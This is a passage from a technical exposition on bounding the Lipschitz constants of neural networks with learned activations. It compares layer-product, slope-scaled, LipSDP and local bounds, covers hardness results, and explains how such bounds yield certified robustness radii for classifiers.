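In $\ell_\infty$, a layer's largest row norm is the exact Lipschitz constant of its linear map, so the middle factor is always 1. (In $\ell_1$ it is 1 here only because all entries of $W_1$ have the same size.) The factor of 2 arises because multiplying the layers' constants treats both hidden neurons as if they could move by the maximum amount at once. If each input coordinate changes by at most $t$, one neuron's input can move by $\sqrt2\,t$, but the sizes of the two neurons' movements sum to at most $\sqrt2\,t$. The output layer multiplies each movement by $1/\sqrt2$ and adds them, so the output moves by at most $t$. The product of the constants instead gives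 a bound of $\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2\,t=2t$.

The theorem's bound also depends on how the network is written. Doubling the first row of $W_1$ and halving the activation that follows it, from $|x|$ to $|x|/2$, leaves the function unchanged. But the longest row now has length 2 and the activation norms are 1.5 and 3, so Theorem 1 with $p=2$ gives $2\sqrt{1.5^2+3^2}\approx6.71$ instead of 4.24. Multiplying each activation norm by the length of its own row, as in $\bigl(\sum_n\beta_n^2\|w_n\|_2^2\bigr)^{1/2}$, avoids this. That expression follows from the same proof, stays at 4.24 under the rescaling, and never exceeds any of the three Euclidean bounds.

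But Theorem 1 can also be tighter than the layer-product bound. Suppose two neurons both have weights $(1,0)$, and one has the activation $10x$ while the other has the zero function. The layer-product bound multiplies the steepest slope, 10, by the spectral norm of the whole matrix, $\sqrt2$, and gives about 14.1. Theorem 1 gives 10, which is the true constant, because the second neuron adds nothing to the sum.

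### Misaligned layers in larger networks

The small network has only one hidden layer, so the loss from multiplying worst cases could not grow much. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* analyses this loss for Euclidean distance. A weight matrix stretches its first right singular vector the most and maps it to the direction of its first left singular vector. The layer-product bound is exact only if the activations turn the left vector of each matrix into the right vector of the next. But activations act on each coordinate separately, so near a given input they can only multiply each coordinate by a slope.

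If the two vectors point in random directions and the layer is wide, the best choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives an alignment of only $1/\pi$, where 1 is perfect. In a network whose matrices each stretch one direction far more than all others, every activation layer therefore reduces the constant by a factor of at least about $\pi$. With five weight matrices and four activation layers between them, the layer-product bound would be about 100 times too large.

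The figure of $1/\pi$ relies on slopes between 0 and 1, which ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all have. A learned activation may also slope downwards. If slopes can range from −1 to 1, as with the absolute value, the same calculation gives an alignment of $2/\pi$, because the activations can flip the sign of a coordinate that would otherwise cancel another. Over four activation layers, the loss falls from about 100 to about 6. The layer-product bound is the same in both cases because it uses only the steepest slope. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the layer-product bound arguably the most popular for large networks, but also criticises it for not exploiting the limited range of slopes of common activations.

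Trained networks are neither random nor perfectly aligned. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* tests ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, trained to reproduce a smooth random function. With only two inputs, a grid search over the input space comes close to the true Lipschitz constant. The table compares this estimate with the product of the layers' spectral norms and the product of their Frobenius norms.

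| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33.0 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 17.1 |

The estimated true Lipschitz constant less than triples between 4 and 10 layers, but the product of the layers' spectral norms goes from 5 times that estimate to more than 1,100 times. Using Frobenius norms instead multiplies the bound by another 20 at 4 layers and about 380 at 10.

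The bound in Proposition 3 would be far larger still, since it multiplies the Frobenius norms by the summed activation norms. Every ReLU has a BV(2) norm of at least 1, whatever its bias, so each of the nine activation layers in the deepest network contributes a factor of at least 20. The resulting bound is above $3\times10^{18}$, while the network's Lipschitz constant is about 17. The comparison is somewhat unfair because these networks were not trained to keep the bound low, but the bound would have to be enormously smaller to be informative.

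### Growth with depth

The effect of depth is easiest to see in a network whose weights cannot amplify anything, such as one with five layers of 100 neurons each, orthogonal weight matrices, and ReLUs without biases. Orthogonal matrices preserve distances and ReLUs never increase them, so the network's true Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

In Theorem 1 with $p=2$, all the row lengths are 1. Each ReLU has norm 2, so a layer contributes

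$$\sqrt{100\cdot2^2}=2\sqrt{100}=20 ,$$

and five layers give $20^5=3.2$ million. Only a factor of $2^5=32$ in this number comes from the BV(2) norm being twice the slope. The other 100,000 comes from adding up 100 separate worst cases in every layer. A sharper bound for each neuron would therefore leave most of the problem in place. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the result would be about a billion.

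The Frobenius versions are looser because an orthogonal 100-by-100 matrix has a Frobenius norm of 10. The $\ell_2$ variant gives $200^5$, or $3.2\times10^{11}$, and Proposition 3 gives $2000^5$, or $3.2\times10^{16}$. By comparison, the layer-product bound with spectral norms and true slopes is 1.

In other architectures, the true Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth. Many deep networks contain skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so the block computes $x+\varphi(x)$. Theorem 1 does not cover them, but Luo and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of networks with such branches by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products. For a single block this gives $1+\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)$. Ten consecutive blocks with $\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)=1$ therefore have a bound of $2^{10}=1{,}024$. If every $\varphi$ is the identity,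 this bound is exact because each block doubles its input.

Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard spread, can have a similar effect even when the weights are orthogonal. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves that the true constant can then grow exponentially with depth. The proof constructs two input matrices that are exponentially close together, one of which has linearly dependent columns, and shows that the network moves them comparatively far apart. Theorem 1 does not cover these layers either, because they do not apply a fixed scalar function to each neuron. A huge bound may therefore come from the method of calculation or from the network itself, and we cannot tell which from the bound alone.

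### A finite limit that training can lower

The theorem's bound can be loose, so its main value is that $C$ is finite for every network with BV(2) activations, whatever shapes training produces. Aziznejad and colleagues also need this fact in their proof that the training problem has a solution. They consider a sequence of networks whose weights and activations converge, and must show that the outputs converge too. A small error in an early layer could prevent this if later layers amplified it by ever larger factors along the sequence. The norms along the sequence stay below a common limit, so the bound for each layer rules this out.

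Training can also penalise the quantities in the bound, because the Frobenius norms and the BV(2) norms are explicit functions of the network's parameters. Training adds penalties on these norms, whereas the bound multiplies the norms, but limiting the total penalty limits every norm and therefore their product. By contrast, *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* proves that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks.

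The same approach works when the activations are fixed. In *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?*, Parhi and Nowak (2021) prove a similar product bound in $\ell_1$ distance for deep ReLU networks, and point out that their training penalty essentially regularises a bound on the Lipschitz constant. Their norm is the sum over ReLUs of the product of incoming and outgoing weights, plus terms for the function's values at zero and at the unit vectors. For $\max(|x_1|,|x_2|)$, with each absolute value written as two ReLUs, it gives $2\sqrt2+2\approx4.83$, while Theorem 1 gives 3 in the same distance.

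Lowering the bound on a network's Lipschitz constant does not necessarily lower the constant itself. In 2019 Aziznejad and Unser wrote that reducing the activation norms helps decrease the network's overall Lipschitz constant. The 2020 paper says more carefully that the penalty keeps the constant from exceeding a certain range but does not ensure that training minimises it. For the rescaled small network, with the first row doubled and its activation halved, Proposition 3 gives a bound of about 10.06. Undoing the rescaling lowers the bound to 8.49, but the network computes $\max(|x_1|,|x_2|)$ in both cases, so its true constant stays at 1.

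## Closer estimates of the true constant

The activations change shape during training, so the bound has to stay simple. Once training ends, the weights and splines are fixed, and we can compute much tighter bounds. The most direct improvement is to replace the BV(2) norm of each activation with its steepest slope.

The slopes of a linear spline are the running sums of its coefficients:

$$b_1,\quad b_1+a_1,\quad b_1+a_1+a_2,\quad\ldots$$

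Let $\alpha$ be the smallest of these sums and $\beta$ the largest. The spline's Lipschitz constant is $s=\max(|\alpha|,|\beta|)$. For the zigzag with 20 corners and a TV(2) of 40, the sums alternate between 1 and −1, so $s=1$.

### Scaling the weights by the slopes

Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the steepest slopes $s_n$ in a layer with weight matrix $W$. Between two inputs $x$ and $y$, the output of neuron $n$ changes by at most $s_n|w_n^\top(x-y)|$, which is the size of the $n$-th entry of $DW(x-y)$. Squaring and summing over the neurons gives

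$$\|\sigma(Wx)-\sigma(Wy)\|_2\le\|DW(x-y)\|_2\le\|DW\|_2\,\|x-y\|_2 .$$

The product of the norms $\|D_lW_l\|_2$ over all layers bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. This slope-scaled bound never exceeds the layer-product bound, because $\|DW\|_2\le(\max_n s_n)\|W\|_2$. It never exceeds the Euclidean BV(2) bounds either, because a matrix's spectral norm is at most its Frobenius norm. For the five orthogonal layers of 100 ReLUs, it gives 1 instead of 3.2 million.

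Doubling a row of $W$ and halving the corresponding activation's input leaves $DW$ unchanged, but the bound still depends on how scale is divided between an activation and the next layer. For example, if two neurons pass their inputs on unchanged, multiplying the first activation by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 raises the bound from 1 to 4, even though the network still computes the same function.

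The usual way to compute a spectral norm is power iteration, which starts with a random vector $v$ of length 1, multiplies it by $A=DW$ and then by $A^\top$, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of its singular value, so the most stretched direction soon dominates and $\|Av\|$ approaches the spectral norm. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and ½ and a starting vector whose entries are equal, the successive estimates are 1.458, 1.996 and 1.99999. Each round takes only two matrix–vector products, but the estimates approach the norm from below, so a run that stops early can return a number too small to be a valid bound.

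### Using the whole interval of slopes

Like the layer-product bound, the slope-scaled bound uses only the steepest slope, which can be wasteful. Consider

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),$$

a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its two weight matrices each have norm $\sqrt2$, so the slope-scaled bound is 2. The slope of $f$ is the first neuron's slope minus the second's. If both lie between 0 and 1, the difference can't exceed 1. A slope of 2 would require a neuron with slope −1.

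Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, built a method called LipSDP on this kind of information. For two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$, let $\Delta u_n$ be the difference in the weighted sum that enters neuron $n$, and $\Delta z_n$ the difference in its output. The ratio of the two lies between $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$, so

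$$(\Delta z_n-\alpha_n\Delta u_n)(\Delta z_n-\beta_n\Delta u_n)\le 0 .$$

Take a network with one hidden layer, so that $\Delta u=W_1\Delta x$ and the output changes by $W_2\Delta z$. Suppose we find a number $\rho$ and non-negative multipliers $\lambda_n$ such that, for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$,

$$\|W_2\Delta z\|_2^2-\rho\|\Delta x\|_2^2\;\le\;2\sum_n\lambda_n(\Delta z_n-\alpha_n\Delta u_n)(\Delta z_n-\beta_n\Delta u_n) .$$

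For any actual pair of inputs the right side is at most zero, so the output moves at most $\sqrt\rho$ times as far as the input. Let $A$, $B$ and $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrices of the $\alpha_n$, $\beta_n$ and $\lambda_n$. The condition then becomes the matrix inequality

$$\begin{pmatrix}-\rho I-2W_1^\top A\Lambda B\,W_1 & W_1^\top(A+B)\Lambda\\ \Lambda(A+B)W_1 & W_2^\top W_2-2\Lambda\end{pmatrix}\preceq 0 ,$$

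where $M\preceq0$ means that $v^\top Mv$ is never positive. For the ramp, $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$ and $\rho=1$ give

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&1&1\\1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v^\top Mv=-(\Delta x-\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)^2 .$$

This is never positive, so the bound is 1, the true constant.

Finding the smallest $\rho$ is a semidefinite program, which has a linear objective and a matrix inequality that is linear in the unknowns. Standard solvers find its global optimum. For a deeper network the matrix is larger, again with one multiplier per neuron. The multipliers also compensate for any shift of scale between an activation and the next layer, so this bound, unlike the slope-scaled one, does not depend on such shifts.

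Learned splines suit this method because their running sums supply $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$ directly. Fazlyab and colleagues assumed that the whole network uses one activation and that its slopes are never negative, but the derivation above needs neither assumption. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) state the inequality with a separate interval for every neuron and prove that narrowing an interval never makes the optimal bound worse.

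LipSDP still lets each neuron's slope take any value in its interval. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP gives 2 because the intervals allow both neurons to have slope 1 at once, although one is always off when the other is on. The product of the two weight matrices also has norm 2. Fazlyab and colleagues treat the norm of this product as a lower bound on a network's true constant, and conclude that their bounds for networks trained on MNIST nearly equal the true constants. The example contradicts that premise. For ReLUs, the norm is a lower bound on what LipSDP can certify, but the true constant can be smaller.

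The LipSDP-Network version of LipSDP should be avoided because it adds invalid constraints on pairs of neurons to the constraints on single neurons. The added constraints treat the difference between two neurons' output changes as if it were slope-restricted too. Suppose that the inputs of two ReLUs both rise by 1, but one ReLU is on and the other off. The difference in their input changes is 0 and the difference in their output changes is 1, so no finite slope can relate them. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, credit *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) with discovering counterexamples to LipSDP-Network, and keep $\Lambda$ diagonal for this reason. LipSDP-Neuron, the version derived above, is sound, and so is LipSDP-Layer, which uses a single multiplier per layer and is faster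 but looser.

The main drawback is computing time. On a nine-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000, so six times the neurons took about 140 times as long. Fazlyab and colleagues reached 500 layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by cutting the network into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds. Each cut brings back the assumption that the worst cases on either side coincide.

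### Splitting the program

Each layer's variables interact only with those of neighbouring layers, so most entries of the large matrix are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses the pattern of these zeros to replace the large inequality with smaller ones, and proves that the resulting estimate equals LipSDP's.

One can also eliminate the layers one at a time. For slopes between 0 and 1, and with the multipliers rescaled, start from $M_1=I$ and compute

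$$M_{k+1}=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kW_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top\Lambda_k$$

for each of the $H$ hidden layers. The Lipschitz bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W_{H+1}M_{H+1}^{-1}W_{H+1}^\top$. Any diagonal $\Lambda_k$ that keeps every $M_k$ positive definite gives a valid bound, so a quick choice costs accuracy but not correctness. As *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* points out, even the layer-product bound corresponds to one particular choice of multipliers.

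ECLipsE, an earlier method by Xu and Sivaranjani, chooses each $\Lambda_k$ by solving one small semidefinite program. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), its memory use does not grow with depth and its running time grows linearly. Its faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no solver. It sets

$$\Lambda_k=\frac{c}{\|W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top\|_2}\,I$$

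with $c=1$. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* shows that any $c$ between 0 and 2 is valid. For the ramp, the bound works out as $\sqrt{2/c}$, which is 1.41 for $c=1$ and 1.03 for $c=1.9$. The gains on larger networks were modest. On three-layer MNIST networks with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, the best of the paper's new formulas lowered ECLipsE-Fast's bounds of about 19 to 20 by 3% to 8%. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the bound fell from 74.57 to 67.64. The best formula and the best $c$ varied between networks, so the paper recommends computing several bounds and keeping the smallest.

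These formulas assume slopes between 0 and 1, but many learned splines have slopes outside that range. Xu and Sivaranjani's 2025 method accepts any slope interval for each neuron. They tested it on random networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons, where LipSDP applied to the whole network exceeded the one-hour limit. Their most accurate variant finished on a single core, and its bounds matched or improved on those of LipSDP-Neuron, which used three cores and split the networks into ten-layer pieces. A closed-form variant was nearly instantaneous, but it requires every activation to be monotonic, which excludes the absolute value and any learned spline with a dip. Xu and Sivaranjani's proof that their small programs always have a solution makes the same assumption.

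Abdeen and colleagues developed RS-LMI, an approximation that needs much less computation, so that they can use it during training. It gives every layer its own condition, $\tau I-W^\top W\succeq0$, and checks it only on a few random directions. The table compares their networks with those trained by GloRo, which uses the layer-product bound, and LipDiff, which turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem.

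| Data and network | Method | Accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Time (s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six layers | GloRo | 77% | 35.45 | 5,520 | 0.51 |
| | LipDiff | 80% | 14.82 | 2,777 | 60.05 |
| | RS-LMI | 83.13% | 13.58 | 1,102 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | GloRo | 35.5% | 195,633 | 2,157 | 5.28 |
| | LipDiff | 66% | 52,546 | 29,648 | 116.8 |
| | RS-LMI | 63% | 65,464 | 1,533 | 5.41 |

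Each method trained its own network, so the lower numbers for RS-LMI do not show that it estimates the constant of a given network more closely. Abdeen and colleagues also prove that their layer-by-layer conditions, if checked in full, give exactly the layer-product bound. Checking only some directions can miss the most stretched one. For a rank-one matrix of norm 1 with 1,000 inputs, a bound of about 0.1 would typically satisfy the condition restricted to ten random directions. The RS-LMI bounds therefore hold only with high probability at best. Computing the full spectral norms after training would show whether the conditions hold in every direction.

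### Bounds near one input

A global bound has to cover inputs that may never occur. Near a particular input $x_c$, each neuron uses only part of its activation, often only one or two pieces of a learned spline.

Suppose the input stays within distance $r$ of $x_c$. If the weighted sum entering a neuron equals $u_c$ at $x_c$ and has Lipschitz constant at most $\ell$, it stays between $u_c-\ell r$ and $u_c+\ell r$. Only the activation's slopes in that range matter. For example, a spline could have slope −½ below −1, slope 1 between −1 and 2, and slope 0 above 2. With $u_c=4$, $\ell=2$ and $r=0.5$, the weighted sum stays between 3 and 5, so the neuron's output is constant. With $r=1.5$, the weighted sum stays between 1 and 7, and the slopes lie between 0 and 1. In both cases the range of slopes is narrower than the global range of −½ to 1.

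Xu and Sivaranjani repeat this calculation layer by layer. In the first layer, $\ell$ is the length of the neuron's weight vector. The narrowed slope intervals in each layer then give smaller values of $\ell$ for the next. If a neuron's interval shrinks to a single slope, the neuron is linear throughout the region, and a layer containing only such neurons merges with the next one.

They tested the method on a random network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLUs, whose layer-product bound is about $3\times10^{10}$. The gradient norm at the chosen input was only 0.0015. As they shrank the radius from 5 to 1/3125, their local bounds fell by many orders of magnitude and approached that gradient norm. The true local constant lies between the local bound and the gradient norm. Luo and colleagues explain that the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function on a convex region is its largest gradient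 norm there, so the gradient norm at any single point is a lower bound. Computing it by automatic differentiation takes little computation, even for networks too large for LipSDP.

The gain on a trained network was smaller but still useful. For an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to have small gradients, the layer-product bound was 236. Local bounds at 20 test images raised the average certified radius by a factor of 6.14. However, each input needs its own calculation, and each bound holds only inside the chosen region.

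### Why the exact constant is out of reach

All these methods return upper bounds because the exact constant is hard to compute. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network defined by two weight matrices has a Lipschitz constant of at most a given number $\ell$. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time in every case. A ReLU is a linear spline, so the result carries over to networks with learned splines.

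*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a rough estimate of the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ constants, within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs. The hypothesis states that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), so the theorem as stated rests on a false assumption.

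Other hardness results do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that approximating the Lipschitz constant of three-layer ReLU networks within any factor is NP-hard, including in Euclidean distance. The reason is easiest to see in networks without biases. Adding a ReLU after the output of a two-layer network gives a network whose constant is zero exactly when the original output is never positive. That condition is hard to decide, and an approximation within any factor would decide it, because it would have to distinguish zero from non-zero. The paper also gives lower bounds on running time that assume the hypothesis, and those no longer have support.

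The Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to approximate even when the network has a single input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 for such networks. The proof uses the small network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, which folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half. Applying it $D$ times creates $2^D$ straight pieces, too many to inspect one by one.

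Hardness results concern the worst case over all networks. The 2020 paper on local constants computes exact values for small ReLU networks, and on a particular network the gap between a gradient lower bound and a LipSDP upper bound may be narrow. But no efficient method can guarantee a narrow gap for every network.

### Functions on every connection

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection has its own learned function and a neuron only adds up what arrives. Output $j$ of a layer is

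$$y_j=\sum_i\varphi_{ji}(x_i) .$$

There is no separate weight matrix whose norm we could take, but the slopes provide one. Let $S_{ji}$ be the steepest slope of $\varphi_{ji}$ in absolute value. If the inputs change by $\Delta x_i$, then

$$|\Delta y_j|\le\sum_iS_{ji}|\Delta x_i| .$$

The right side is entry $j$ of $S|\Delta x|$, where $|\Delta x|$ is the vector of absolute changes and has the same Euclidean norm as $\Delta x$. Taking Euclidean norms gives $\|\Delta y\|_2\le\|S\|_2\|\Delta x\|_2$. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the spectral norm of $S$, its matrix of slope limits, and the product of these norms over all layers bounds the network's Lipschitz constant.

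Tankman (2026), in *Layer-wise Lipschitz-Product Control*, studies a simpler quantity $P$, the product of each layer's steepest slope. Tankman considers functions built from finitely many additions, subtractions, multiplications, sines and cosines of inputs between 0 and 1. If every multiplication also receives values between 0 and 1, some Kolmogorov–Arnold network approximates the function as closely as desired with $P\le1$, however many inputs there are.

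$P$ is not itself a Lipschitz bound, because it ignores how a layer's connections add up. Tankman illustrates this with the product $xy$, computed in three layers from the identity

$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2}{4}-\frac{(x-y)^2}{4} .$$

No function in these layers has a slope above 1, so $P=1$, which is smaller than the Lipschitz constant of $xy$ on the unit square, $\sqrt2$. To get a valid bound, Tankman multiplies $P$ by the largest layer width once for every layer. With three layers of two units each, this gives $2^3=8$. The matrices of slope limits have norms 2, 1 and $\sqrt2$, and multiplying these norms gives a bound of 2.83. Part of the remaining excess comes from discarding the signs of the slopes. The functions in the first layer are straight lines, so we can use their signed slopes, which lowers the layer's norm to $\sqrt2$ and the bound to 2.

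For longer formulas, the width factor makes Tankman's bound useless. The product of ten inputs takes nine multiplications, for which his construction allows up to 27 layers and a width of up to 82. At those limits, the bound is $82^{27}$, or about $5\times10^{51}$, while the true constant is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. The theorem also guarantees only that a network with small $P$ exists, and ordinary training may not find it.

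For a trained Kolmogorov–Arnold network, LipSDP is an alternative to multiplying the norms. Copying each input once per outgoing connection turns every $\varphi_{ji}$ into an ordinary neuron with its own slope interval, and the next weight matrix sums the neurons' outputs. The star classifier with 468 connections becomes a network of 468 neurons, well within the sizes that Fazlyab and colleagues handled.

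## From a Lipschitz bound to a certified prediction

For the linear classifier with weights $(3,4)$, we divided the score of 20 by the Lipschitz constant of 5 to get the distance to the decision boundary. For a deep network, the same division gives a lower bound on the distance. With several classes, we divide the margin instead of a single score, and the divisor must account for two scores changing at once.

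### The margin certificate

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of class scores, $y$ the predicted class and $M$ the margin. Suppose $F$ is $L$-Lipschitz in $\ell_p$ distance. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by a vector $d$ with $\|d\|_p\le L\|\delta\|_p$. The lead of class $y$ over a rival $j$ shrinks by $d_j-d_y$, and Hölder's inequality gives

$$d_j-d_y\;\le\;|d_j|+|d_y|\;\le\;2^{1/q}\bigl(|d_j|^p+|d_y|^p\bigr)^{1/p}\;\le\;2^{1/q}L\,\|\delta\|_p ,$$

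where $1/p+1/q=1$. The lead over every rival was at least $M$, so the prediction stays the same as long as

$$\|\delta\|_p<\frac{M}{2^{1/q}L} .$$

The right side is the certified radius. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves the Euclidean case, where the divisor is $\sqrt2\,L$. The divisor is $L$ in $\ell_1$ and $2L$ in $\ell_\infty$. Brau and colleagues state the general form and cite *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) for a proof.

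The factor $\sqrt2$ appears because a perturbation can change both scores at once. It moves the score vector by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$ in Euclidean distance. The gap between the top score and a rival shrinks most when the top score falls by $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt2$ and the rival rises by the same amount, which reduces the gap by $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$. No divisor smaller than $\sqrt2$ would be valid for every network. For example, a network that returns its two inputs as scores has $L=1$. At $(1,0)$ its margin is 1 and its certified radius is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary $x_1=x_2$.

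If the sign of a single score $f(x)$ determines the class, the certified radius is $|f(x)|/L$. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts from this case and treats a classifier with $N$ classes as $N-1$ such comparisons. If each class instead has its own 1-Lipschitz network, each score can change by up to $\|\delta\|_2$, so the gap between two scores can shrink by up to $2\|\delta\|_2$. The margin must therefore exceed $2\varepsilon$ to certify a radius of $\varepsilon$, as *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* points out.

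Bounding the gaps directly is often better. Suppose the last layer is linear with rows $w_j$, and $L_{\text{sub}}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before it. The gap between classes $y$ and $j$ then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_{\text{sub}}\|w_y-w_j\|_2$. We divide each gap by this bound, and the smallest result is the certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues use this version in their experiments. For example, if the rows are $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, the last matrix has spectral norm $\sqrt{200}$, so the first formula divides the margin by $20L_{\text{sub}}$. The difference of the rows has length 2, so the second formula divides by only $2L_{\text{sub}}$ and certifies ten times the radius. The second formula never certifies a smaller radius than the first with $L=L_{\text{sub}}\|W\|_2$, because $\|w_y-w_j\|_2\le\sqrt2\,\|W\|_2$.

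A local bound can replace $L$ if it holds within some distance $r$ of the input. The certified radius is then the smaller of $r$ and the ratio.

### Three radii for one input

The small network that computes $\max(|x_1|,|x_2|)$ becomes a classifier if we compare its output with 0.5. The decision boundary is the edge of a square with sides of length 1, centred on the origin. At the input $(0.9,0)$, the output exceeds the threshold by 0.4. The nearest point of the boundary is $(0.5,0)$, so the true distance to the boundary is also 0.4.

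The certified radius is 0.4 divided by whichever bound we use. The table also gives the share of a larger square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, where the bound certifies a radius of at least 0.1.

| Bound | Value | Certified radius at (0.9, 0) | Share certified at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes and spectral norms | 1 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Theorem 1, $p=2$ | $3\sqrt2\approx4.24$ | 0.094 | 15% |
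| Proposition 3 | $6\sqrt2\approx8.49$ | 0.047 | 0% |

All three radii are valid, but the last bound certifies no points at a radius of 0.1, even though 80.2% of points are at least that far from the boundary. Certifying a point at that radius would require an output at least 0.85 away from the threshold, and outputs on this square range only from 0 to 1.

If the threshold rule is also the correct labelling, the last column is the classifier's certified robust accuracy at radius 0.1, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least 0.1. It is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust at that radius. Attacks give an upper bound, because any input for which they find an adversarial example within the radius is not robust.

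On real networks the two limits can be far apart. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the gap in a small classifier of 28-by-28 images, trained without controlling its Lipschitz constant. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median adversarial perturbation that DeepFool found had length 0.97. They attributed a factor of 39.9 to the difference between their bound and the global constant, 1.13 to the difference between the global and local constants, and 1.82 to the rest. They estimated both constants from below, using the largest gradients they found, so the first factor may be somewhat too high. Even so, a perfect global bound would have closed most of the gap. After training with a loss that enlarges the margin relative to the bound, the three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15.

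### A large margin without a known constant

Neural networks often produce large margins, but a large margin does not guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around a CIFAR-10 photograph for ResNet-56, a standard image classifier with 56 layers. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length spread evenly over the image alters each value by about a third of one grey level out of 255.

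For the same photograph, a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24. By the formula, its margin must be about $0.24\sqrt2\approx0.34$, a thirtieth of the ResNet's. The ResNet's margin falls at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least $146/\sqrt2$, or roughly 100. As with the linear classifier, the certified radius depends only on the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant.

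### Limits of the certificate

A certificate guarantees that a network's prediction stays the same near an input, whether or not that prediction is correct. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an unlimited certified radius at every input. Certified mistakes can also be common in practice. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, trained a classifier on HIGGS, a two-class data set from particle physics. With exact arithmetic, his method certified 82.9% of the test points at the chosen radius, but only 62.7% were both certified and correct. This means 20.2% were certified but misclassified, which is more than two-thirds of the classifier's mistakes.

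The certificate also holds for only one distance, and converting it to another can greatly reduce the radius. If no value of an image with $n$ values changes by more than $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$, the image moves at most $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean distance. A Euclidean radius of 0.3 on a 784-pixel MNIST image therefore covers a change of 0.0107 to every pixel, or two whole grey levels. A radius of 0.141 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, covers only 0.65 of a grey level, so changing every value by one level takes the image outside the certified region.

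Some changes move an image far in Euclidean distance without affecting how a person reads it. If a handwritten 1 is a white line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels black and 20 white. This moves the image by $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$, about 21 times the certified radius of 0.3. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves it by 2.8. A person would still read a 1 in both cases, but the certificate covers neither. The network may still classify such images correctly, but showing this takes other evidence.

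### When the computed bound is too small

The proof requires $L$ to be an upper bound. If a program returns too small a value for $L$, the radius comes out too large and the guarantee is false. A certifier is sound if this never happens.

Power iteration underestimates the norm when it stops early, which makes the certified radius too large. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and ½, its first estimate of 1.458 would inflate the radius by 37%. Errors in different layers multiply. Power iteration can also fail to find the norm if the starting vector is perpendicular to the most stretched direction.

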